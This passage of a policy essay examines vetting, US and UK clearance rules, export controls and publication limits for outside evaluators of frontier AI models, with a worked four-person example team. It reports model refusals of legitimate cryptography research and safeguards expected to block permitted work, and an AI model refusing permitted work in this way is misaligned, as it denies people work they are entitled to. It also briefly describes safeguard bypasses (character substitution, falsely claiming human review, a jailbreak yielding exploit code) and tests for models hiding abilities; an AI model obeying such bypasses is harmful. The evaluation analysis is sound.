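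Their paper lists these checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, a ranking that rests on a small exercise. Five interviews helped the researchers draw up an initial list of projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop then expanded the list and scored each project's importance, seven other people estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing work on each subject. They calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

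The experts scored importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. Background checks averaged 24.2 on the converted scale. If all 14 experts scored the idea, one person changing a 5 to a 4 would have reduced that average to about 17.8 and lowered the cost-effectiveness score by more than a quarter. The experts also disagreed more about this idea than about the average project.

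Background checks ranked 11th out of 68 in the raw figures. They entered the published list after the researchers merged three overlapping topics and added another to keep the lists balanced. The result is reasonable evidence that informed people consider the idea worth pursuing, but the exact rank means little.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and model evaluations to AI companies and governments. Two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this and acknowledges that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, but does not list background checks among those. Outside reviewers with no financial interest examined the paper. But because Irregular tests models as an outside firm, a vetting scheme could cover its own employees and might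 favour firms large enough to handle the paperwork.

These proposals are also less independent than they look. Sella Nevo led the RAND study, wrote the 2025 essay and was a senior author of the 2026 priorities paper. Two other people from Irregular who worked on that paper appear in the SL5 Standard's acknowledgements. The shared recommendation that AI companies strengthen vetting is the view of a fairly small group of security specialists, and researchers who evaluate models might weigh the drawbacks differently.

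### What a visitor learns

Besides the weights, developers have secrets small enough for a person to remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights and defines five levels of protection, ISL1 to ISL5.

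An insight may be in a few lines of code, a document or an engineer's head, and a visitor can pick it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A sentence describing a new training method might take up 200 bytes, a ten-billionth of the size of a two-terabyte set of weights. No limit on outgoing data could be tight enough to stop that sentence, and the visitor could also memorize it.

Someone who steals an AI developer's methods instead of its model weights still needs computing power, data and skilled staff to use them. But the methods can improve many future models, while a set of weights becomes outdated. A state with a strong AI industry might therefore prefer the methods, whereas a criminal group would have much more use for a finished model.

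Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, so that few people or places hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary company practice. ISL3 adds controls on insider risk and formal classification of insights. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Under the framework, each organisation decides which insights need these protections.

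The risk from evaluators depends on where they work and what they ask to see. Someone who queries a model from another building learns little about how the developer made it, but an embedded evaluator who attends research meetings for a year could learn a great deal without accessing the weights. Deep evaluations can also require training details, because a test for hidden behaviour may depend on how the developer trained the model.

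The example team could reduce the risk by working away from the developer's research floor and asking for training details only when a finding made them relevant. One team member could read the most sensitive documents and give the others only the conclusions they needed. Vetting has a clearer role in protecting this information, and knowledge of how to defeat safeguards, than in protecting the weights.

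### Where visiting evaluators fit

Outsiders appear in RAND's framework mainly as attackers, suppliers or hired testers of the security system. At SL3, the developer gives an elite outside team employee logins, the system's design and code, and any further access that would let it test more of the defences. RAND describes no similar role for people who test the model itself.

SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights. This seems to refer to other companies' software and would not necessarily exclude an evaluator who used an approved interface. Under SL4, third parties may never access the weights or the protected machines that hold them. Under a natural reading, an outside evaluator could still query the model as a customer does but could not run programs on its internals. A developer that moved from SL3 to SL4 might therefore end outside white-box evaluation when its models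 became dangerous enough to need it.

The rule should instead forbid third parties from holding or copying the weights, but let them use the same restricted interfaces as staff. This would keep most of the protection, since a limit on output works equally well against employees and visitors. A developer could also reclassify evaluators as staff, but that would weaken the separation from the developer that makes their findings credible.

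The SL5 Standard provides for visiting suppliers, who need escorts, and for outside developers of components, who receive sensitivity levels. It has no category for model evaluators, who could fit into either arrangement, though either would have drawbacks. If a team of four evaluators worked as escorted visitors in one Red Zone for 20 eight-hour days, two SenL-5 holders would spend a combined 320 hours escorting them and would see everything the team did.

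Giving evaluators their own sensitivity levels would avoid some of this, but the conditions assume a person with one employer. SenL-3 limits other employment, and SenL-5 restricts what people do after they leave. Evaluators normally test models from several competing companies. They would also have to complete a long form about their private lives for the company whose product they were judging. An independent body could collect the form and tell the company only the result.

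At SL5, the example team's evaluators could no longer connect from their own office to weights in the developer's data centre. Every access point would have to be in a Red Zone on the isolated network, so the team would have to travel to one unless the developer built one somewhere such as a government testing institute.

The other proposals leave similar gaps. Gekker and colleagues include contractors in their vetting scheme, which would cover evaluators hired by a developer but perhaps not those paid by a government or foundation. The data centres Nevo proposes would admit only people needed to run them, so an evaluator could enter only if the rules counted independent testing as part of a site's operation. The SL5 Standard also does not settle how a developer should screen people who are not US citizens, who make up half of the example team.

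## Who a clearance requirement would exclude

People who are not US citizens cannot hold a US security clearance, however trustworthy they are. If developers required one for deep access to a model, the British academic and the Chinese citizen would have to leave the example team. The requirement would also exclude many US academics and small organisations, because they could not get a clearance in time or could not afford one.

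### The citizenship rule and its exception

Executive Order 12968 (1995) restricts eligibility for classified information to US citizens. Permanent residents do not qualify, even after decades in the country. An agency with compelling reasons can grant limited access to non-citizens with special expertise. This access covers a specific programme or contract, at a level no higher than the United States would release to the person's own country. Officials must also be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life.

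Non-citizens on a contractor's staff can get access through an exception called a Limited Access Authorization. The industrial security rule in eCFR reserves it for rare cases in which a government contract urgently needs a non-citizen's unique or unusual skills and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* limits it to Secret information. The company must first obtain either a written decision that the information may go to the person's country or an export licence from the State Department. The applicant then undergoes the same investigation as someone seeking a Top Secret clearance. Non-citizens cannot get interim access, and any access they are granted ends with the project.

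The authorisation never covers intelligence information, communications security or nuclear Restricted Data. The classified tests that evaluators are most likely to run are of models' cyber and nuclear abilities. These tests may well involve the excluded categories, so the authorisation would seldom help.

The British academic might qualify to work on a model tuned on less sensitive military data if no US citizen could do the job. The Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, because US officials would have to decide that the information could be released to China, and they would struggle to investigate any part of the past ten years that the person spent there.

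### Cleared allies

A clearance from an allied government does not automatically count in the United States. Citizens of NATO countries who work for a cleared US company can see NATO's classified information if their own government certifies them, but only for a specific NATO contract, so this arrangement does not cover a test for a US developer.

Allied organisations have a better route, because a cleared US company can ask DCSA to confirm, through the other government, that a foreign subcontractor holds its own country's facility clearance. The confirmation lasts a year, and the US company needs an export authorisation before it negotiates or awards the contract. A British evaluation firm that is ineligible for a US facility clearance might join a classified test this way, provided US officials agreed to release the information to the UK.

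Access to unclassified models can still depend on politics. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

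The UK government announced in October that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. AISI can get its staff vetted to British government standards, but better vetting would not have answered the White House's objection.

A US clearance requirement could also conflict with European law. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts for this work. Most of those experts would presumably be Europeans. A developer could then face an EU demand to give them deep access and a US rule forbidding it.

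### British nationality and residence rules

The UK is less strict about citizenship. According to SecurityClearedJobs' *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, applicants for Security Check, the clearance for regular access to Secret material, do not usually have to be British citizens but must normally have lived in the UK for the previous five years. Employers also check nationality and immigration status before vetting begins, and some posts, including those in the intelligence agencies, are open only to British citizens.

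The residence rule exists because officials need records to check. However, Senedd's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), guidance for people applying to work at the Welsh parliament, explains that a lack of UK residence does not necessarily prevent clearance if the checks can still provide enough assurance.

This approach is fairer to long-settled immigrants than the US one, but it disadvantages people who have just moved for a job. If the example test took place at AISI under Security Check rules, the British academic could probably take part, assuming they live in the UK, but the two Americans and the Chinese citizen, who all live in the United States, probably could not.

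### Deemed exports

Foreign nationals can lose access to a model even when nothing about it is classified. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague may therefore need a licence to export it to China. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under these rules, so some people who cannot get a clearance can still work with export-controlled technology.

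Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk that the technology will be diverted. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Under separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

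A model complicates this system because it can produce controlled information on demand. According to a Just Security article, a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release such information to whoever runs it, and the developer cannot always know beforehand which rules an answer will fall under. The article concludes that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from models in general. This restriction would exclude far fewer people than a clearance requirement.

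### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed a much broader restriction. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A report by Amazon researchers then reached the government. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

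On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect as soon as it arrived, at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

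Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the action a misunderstanding and said that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later tested this and found that even much weaker models could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence of a greater danger.

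The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several novelties:

- The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
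- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreign person in the world.

One of Anthropic's customers, a US company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

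The government reversed the policy in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

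By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also promised the government more access to future models before release.

For two weeks, Anthropic had to repair a safeguard while its foreign staff could not use the affected model. AISI was among the organisations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and three days after the launch the order would also have barred its British staff from using the model without a licence.

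A nationality rule that took effect overnight left no time to vet anyone, though officials could in principle have considered licences person by person. Just Security points out that the government could impose the same kind of rule on any future model. An evaluation that depends on foreign staff could therefore stop halfway through, regardless of the developer's opinion of them.

### Universities and their staff

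Academics who are US citizens meet the citizenship rule but face other obstacles. A contractor's employee waits about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, most of an academic year. A company can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, not for a subcontractor's staff. If a developer hired a university laboratory to test a classified model, the university would need its own facility clearance and would have to request its staff's clearances itself.

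The developer could instead hire a professor individually as a consultant. The professor could see classified material only on the developer's premises, except during authorised visits elsewhere, and could not discuss it with students who lacked clearances. A company must also request clearances for no more people than it needs, so it would struggle to justify clearing a whole research group because one doctoral student might have a useful idea.

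Many universities also limit secret work. Stanford and MIT, for example, keep classified research off their main campuses, although MIT runs a separate laboratory for it. Professors can still hold clearances and advise the government, as members of the JASON science advisory group do. But they usually do this work without the students, shared code and foreign colleagues that make a university laboratory productive.

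Secrecy can also exclude foreign students through export rules. US rules generally exempt the results of research that a university intends to publish freely. A university that accepts national security restrictions on publication can lose that exemption, and its foreign students may then need licences to take part. A laboratory could therefore lose members even if the government never classified their work.

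### Fixed costs for small organisations

The government does not charge organisations for clearances, but much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever an organisation's size. If an evaluator needs a secure room that costs $1 million to build and a security officer who costs $150,000 a year, it must pay those amounts whether it is large or small.

| | 15 employees | 1,500 employees |
|---|---|---|
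| Secure room, per employee | $66,667 | $667 |
| Security officer, per employee per year | $10,000 | $100 |

The table somewhat overstates the difference, because a larger organisation would need more rooms and security staff if many of its employees did classified work. A small evaluator could also share another organisation's room or hire a part-time security officer.

Delays in granting clearances affect small organisations most. If an organisation has four evaluators and one is waiting for a clearance, a quarter of its team cannot do classified work. Organisations also cannot have extra people cleared in reserve, so a small one whose only cleared biologist resigns may have no replacement for months. A large defence contractor can move a cleared employee from another project. A clearance requirement would therefore favour established contractors over the small nonprofits that developed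 many of the current tests.

### How many people the rule would exclude

US AI research appears to depend heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of the China-educated researchers, 72% worked at US institutions.

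Neither figure measures citizenship, because some researchers born abroad have become US citizens and some who studied abroad were born in the US. Neither source gives the share who are US citizens, but as an illustration, if half of the 70% are, the citizenship rule would exclude 35% of leading researchers. If three-quarters are, it would exclude about 18%. Some naturalised citizens would also find it harder to get cleared because they have close relatives abroad.

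The figures also describe researchers in general, and there appears to be no published count of the citizenship of people who evaluate frontier models or do white-box work. Evidence about the main organisations suggests that the loss would be large. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg, and nearly all its staff are presumably ineligible for US clearances. Apollo Research also began in London. Excluding these two organisations would remove a substantial part of the field's experience, even if every evaluator in the United States were a citizen.

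### Whether a smaller pool finds fewer dangers

Losing evaluators is a safety problem only if the remaining ones miss something as a result. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of finding a particular hidden fault in the time available, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* evaluators finds it is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

| Evaluators | Chance that at least one finds the fault |
|---|---|
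| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Halving a team of four reduces the chance by 23 percentage points, compared with about ten for a team of 20. Exclusion therefore does the most damage when few people have access to begin with, as is usual in white-box testing.

The effect of a clearance requirement depends on which skills it removes, because real evaluators do not find faults independently of one another. If all four learned the same methods from the same supervisor, they would tend to miss the same faults, so losing two of them would matter less. The loss would matter more if the two excluded people had different training from the rest.

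For nuclear weapons, a pool of cleared experts is better, because scientists at the national laboratories know the classified facts needed to judge a model's answers. The case is more mixed for biology, because academics and companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and most of it is unclassified.

The ability to study a model's internals is probably the scarcest skill. People have learned it mainly at AI companies, universities and small nonprofits, and having a clearance doesn't indicate that someone has it. A weapons physicist could learn the methods, but probably not during a four-week test. Losing one foreign specialist could leave a team with nobody who can check whether a model recognises that it is being tested without showing it in its output.

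Having more testers seems to help find attacks on a model's safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found a technique that Anthropic had to block. This is limited evidence for having more testers, because Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It also doesn't show that any testers must be foreign, because the researchers' nationalities are not public.

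Uncleared testers can fill part of the gap. As part of its response to the Amazon report, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Such programmes can attract far more people than any clearance system, and they pose little risk to the weights because the testers only query the model.

But these testers cannot examine a model that the developer uses only in-house, or see the internal signals that might reveal a concealed ability. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated. If so, members of the public will be able to do less and less of the work that excluded white-box evaluators would have done.

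### The case for excluding foreign nationals

There are serious arguments for restricting access by citizenship. A government can check its own citizens' records much more easily than records held by a rival state. China's National Intelligence Law requires its citizens to support state intelligence work, and the authorities there can pressure their relatives. Among the American spies in Herbig's study, divided loyalties became a more common motive after 1990. A citizenship rule is cruder than individual vetting, but it also stops a skilled agent who would pass an investigation.

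Theft of the weights by a spy is also harder to correct than a team's failure to find a dangerous ability. Nobody can get stolen weights back, but another team may find the ability later, or the developer may notice signs of it after release and restrict the model. This argument is much weaker for a model that the developer is about to use widely inside its own company, where a missed fault could do harm before anyone looked again.

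Supporters of exclusion can also point out that white-box testing needs few people. Suppose 100 researchers have the necessary skills, 40 of them are foreign, and developers have places for 20. A citizenship rule would somewhat reduce the quality and variety of the testers, but the 60 citizens could still fill every place. The argument fails for a speciality with only three experts, two of whom are foreign.

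The main difficulty is that developers employ many foreign researchers, so excluding a few foreign evaluators would do little to keep the weights from a foreign state. To be consistent, a government would have to exclude those researchers too, as the Commerce Department did in June. Just Security argues that such a policy would push talented people towards foreign competitors, and notes that China already recruits top AI researchers from abroad.

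Excluding people is therefore easiest to justify for the few roles where technical limits cannot protect the secrets, and hardest to justify when the person has less access than the developer's own foreign employees.

### Who remains on the example team

The table applies the different rules to the four evaluators, assuming that the Chinese citizen is not a US permanent resident.

| Rule | US engineer | US postdoctoral researcher | British academic | Chinese citizen |
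|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance | Yes, perhaps quickly | After a long wait | Only for some Secret material, in rare cases | No |
| Licence for all foreign nationals, as in June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only with a licence | Only with a licence, which officials might well refuse |
| Ordinary export rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, with few limits | Yes, except for tests that could produce controlled technology |

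Under a clearance requirement, the US engineer would probably start the test alone, and the postdoctoral researcher might not be cleared until after it had ended. If each evaluator had an independent 20% chance of finding a given fault, the team's chance of finding it would fall from 59% with four evaluators to 20% with one.

Because the developer's model is unclassified, the team can stay together under ordinary export rules if it divides the work carefully. The US engineer should ask the questions about biological weapons, and the Chinese citizen should not see the answers. The Chinese citizen could study the model's internal signals on harmless text with a probe that returns only scores. The other two could retrain the model and attack its safeguards. The British academic should leave any answer that might contain controlled technology to the Americans until an export lawyer has checked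 it.

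## Independence and publication under clearance rules

If a developer's model needed classified handling, the US engineer would probably be the only member of the example team who could start the test on time. The engineer would then be the only one able to report on it, and would need official permission to publish anything that drew on classified material. A cleared evaluator can still criticise a developer or a government, but officials can control the evidence, delay its publication and end the access the evaluator's work depends on.

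### A lifelong promise

Before seeing classified information, a person signs Standard Form 312, a contract with the US government. The signer promises never to give classified information to anyone not authorised to receive it, and to check with an official when unsure whether something is classified. The promise lasts for life unless the government releases the person in writing. If the signer breaks it, the government can, apart from any prosecution, withdraw the clearance, ask a court to stop publication and claim any money the disclosure earned.

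The form restricts only the disclosure of information, so an evaluator may say publicly that a developer is careless, provided the statement reveals nothing classified. But if that opinion rests on a classified test, the evaluator may be unable to give reasons, and the developer can easily dismiss unexplained criticism.

People who receive sensitive compartmented information sign a second agreement, which requires prepublication review. They must submit any writing, including fiction, that contains such information or that they have reason to believe derives from it, before showing it to anyone who isn't authorised to see it. The agency is supposed to reply within 30 working days. Some intelligence agencies have broader rules for their own staff.

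The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst who had served in Saigon, had promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the US withdrawal from Vietnam, without submitting the manuscript. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still let the government take all his profits, in a six-to-three decision made without oral argument. It reasoned that Snepp had breached his position of trust when he denied the CIA the chance to review the book. In dissent, Justice Stevens warned that an agency could use its review to delay a critical work or persuade the author to soften it.

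The ruling means the government can punish an author for skipping the review even if the book does no harm. Five former officials later challenged the whole system in *Edgar v. Haines*, arguing that its rules were vague and its delays long. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

These duties could affect the example team even though its model is unclassified. If the US engineer once worked on signals intelligence and signed the second agreement, a report on the model's hacking abilities might draw on what the engineer learned in that work. A cautious engineer would submit the draft. If the agency received the draft on Monday 1 February 2027, the first working day after the test, it would have until about 16 March to reply. The developer might have released the model by then. The other three authors never signed anything, but they would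 have to wait or publish without the engineer's part.

### Withdrawing a clearance as pressure

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, a former director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Trump had dismissed Krebs in November 2020 after Krebs publicly defended the security of that year's election. The order also suspended, pending review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked, though it contained no accusation that his colleagues there had mishandled secrets.

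SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying that the fight was his and not the company's.

A small evaluation company would be much more exposed. If it had four cleared staff who all worked on classified tests, the same kind of order would stop that work in a day. Its directors would have a strong reason to keep an outspoken colleague quiet before anyone in government complained, and nobody outside the company would see it happen.

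Court challenges to similar orders have since had some success, even though the *Egan* decision makes judges reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie, including its provision on the firm's clearances. In December 2025 another judge temporarily blocked the government from enforcing a presidential order under which Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, had lost his clearance. Both rulings came from trial judges, and Zaid waited about nine months for his. An evaluator who won after the same wait would still have missed the release of several models.

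The practice continued in August 2026, when the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*. The Pentagon alleged that he had disclosed sensitive information about Air Force One's capabilities to the media. Kendall's case differs from Krebs's because the Pentagon accused him of a specific disclosure, which would be an ordinary ground for revocation if true. But the public cannot easily judge such an accusation, because the evidence is likely to be secret.

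### Government tests that run partly in secret

Three government testing programmes already involve vetted staff or classified material, and they differ greatly in how much they publish.

| | Who tests | What stays secret | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Classified tests and developers' confidential information | The number of assessments and a few reports |
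| White House cybersecurity review | Government agencies | The framework, the benchmark and the threshold for inclusion | That the review exists and is officially voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's own vetted staff and outside partners | Dangerous details and developers' confidential information | Regular results, some without the models' names |

CAISI, the US testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had recently renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes provide versions with weaker safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has published far fewer reports than it has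 completed assessments.

Secret testing can still improve a model. In earlier work with Anthropic, the centre found that people could get past safeguards by substituting characters or by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. The public knows about them because someone chose to disclose them, and it cannot count the weaknesses that developers did not fix.

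CAISI's independence is doubtful. It has no permanent basis in law, so a president could reorganise or close it. Its appointed director, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job, but the White House forced him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. A concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, but his removal also showed the centre's staff which companies it was risky to seem close to.

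The White House review is more secretive. Campus Technology reported in August that customers would not know which tests the government had run, what counted as passing, or how one model compared with another. That month five Democratic senators asked who would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Campus Technology notes that the government can use its contracts, research funding and export controls to press developers to join a voluntary scheme.

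The government may already be using such pressure. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not name the models or its sources, so it is uncertain how widespread the pressure is. VandeHei approves of the government's approach overall and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff for the job. But if officials are in effect deciding which models reach the market, developers need published criteria and a way to appeal, and the June executive order provides neither.

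RUSI contrasts the US arrangement with the European Union's, where a published law sets out when officials may demand access to a model and how they may use it. Like their US counterparts, EU officials can keep the details of a test confidential, but in the EU outsiders can read the rules and argue that officials have broken them.

Britain's AISI requires a baseline check of identity, right to work and criminal record before anyone joins. It prefers candidates who could pass a further counter-terrorism check, and some posts need Security Check clearance. Its staff also work under the Official Secrets Act. AISI still publishes a good deal. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models, which it identified only by colours. Some of them answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training, and all five were highly vulnerable to basic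 attacks on their safeguards. AISI published neither the questions nor the answers. In 2026 it disclosed the failure in its own cyber test, which reflected badly only on AISI.

AISI's record is good evidence that vetted people can publish useful findings, but weaker evidence that they can publish against their employer's wishes, because the institute decides what to release. The institute also depends on developers for early access, and its use of colours in place of model names spared them any public comparison.

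### The NSA and codebreaking research

The question of who may publish had concerned government tests, but in December 2026 it arose over developers' own research. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement* of 5 December (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

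The NSA was considering much stricter rules, according to a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources and carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One proposal would require US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. Another would give the NSA a first look at significant findings from AI-assisted codebreaking. A third would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

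The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026), the agency said it was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and people. DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. Its statement is therefore compatible with most of what Reuters reported.

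Clearances suit a cryptographic discovery better than model weights, because an employee can remember the central idea of an attack but can't memorize the weights. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such research and when.

The objections are nevertheless serious. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, a pause of that length could use up most of the lead it was supposed to protect. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*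 (Geller, 2026) describes similar opposition from large companies and independent experts.

The other source said that officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. The classification order does not normally let officials classify research that a company paid for itself, so the NSA would need the companies' agreement, a contract or a new law. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might well agree.

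The proposals could also reach people who have never worked for an AI company. Grubbs (2026) writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models were already refusing to help colleagues in academic cryptography with work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic had just barred customers, even those in its programme for verified security professionals, from using its models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The company warned that the safeguards might also block legitimate work in number theory and the design of new cryptography.

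Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but that could include a large share of cryptographers' sessions. In an openly angry essay, Grubbs predicts that big companies will negotiate exceptions while small firms and independent researchers go without. Evaluators would probably face the same disparity, since AISI or a large contractor could ask for an unrestricted version but a doctoral student checking a developer's claims could not.

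A first look at papers before publication would have an effect like prepublication review, but on people who had never asked to see a government secret. In 1981 a study group of academics recommended a similar arrangement, in which cryptographers would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. One member, George Davida, dissented. Three years earlier, the government had given him a secrecy order over an encryption device, then withdrawn the order after protests.

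The NSA is also an awkward choice of first reader, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It could gain from keeping a weakness secret and leaving everyone else exposed. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the agency secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that NIST withdrew the algorithm after the Snowden leaks. In this case the NSA did warn the public, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than the companies had expected. Any rule giving the NSA a first look should still set a date after which the researchers may warn the people affected.

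### Dangerous details and claims nobody can check

Publishing a detailed finding can help people cause harm. An evaluator who publishes the prompts that made a model design a pathogen gives readers the method and perhaps the design itself. A published cyber benchmark could help attackers measure and improve their own tools. In cryptography, even a hint can be dangerous, because someone who knows which algorithm is weak can direct their own AI system at it. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

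Openness is valuable because people make mistakes and have interests. When a developer says its model passed a secret test, customers have to trust both the developer and the tester, and outsiders cannot point out that the test was too easy. Castro gives the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device proposed by the Clinton administration in 1993, for which the government would hold spare keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, experimented with the device and found that a user could defeat this arrangement. The chip's encryption algorithm was classified, but Blaze did not need it, because the flaw was in a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try them until one worked. Officials with every clearance had either missed this flaw or accepted it.

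Officials classify too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said about three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. They may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but are rarely punished for classifying something harmless.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows how secrecy can affect a safety investigation. In 1948, a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and requested the accident report. The government refused to produce it on grounds of national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained a copy about half a century later. It described failures in the aircraft's maintenance but contained no details of the secret equipment.

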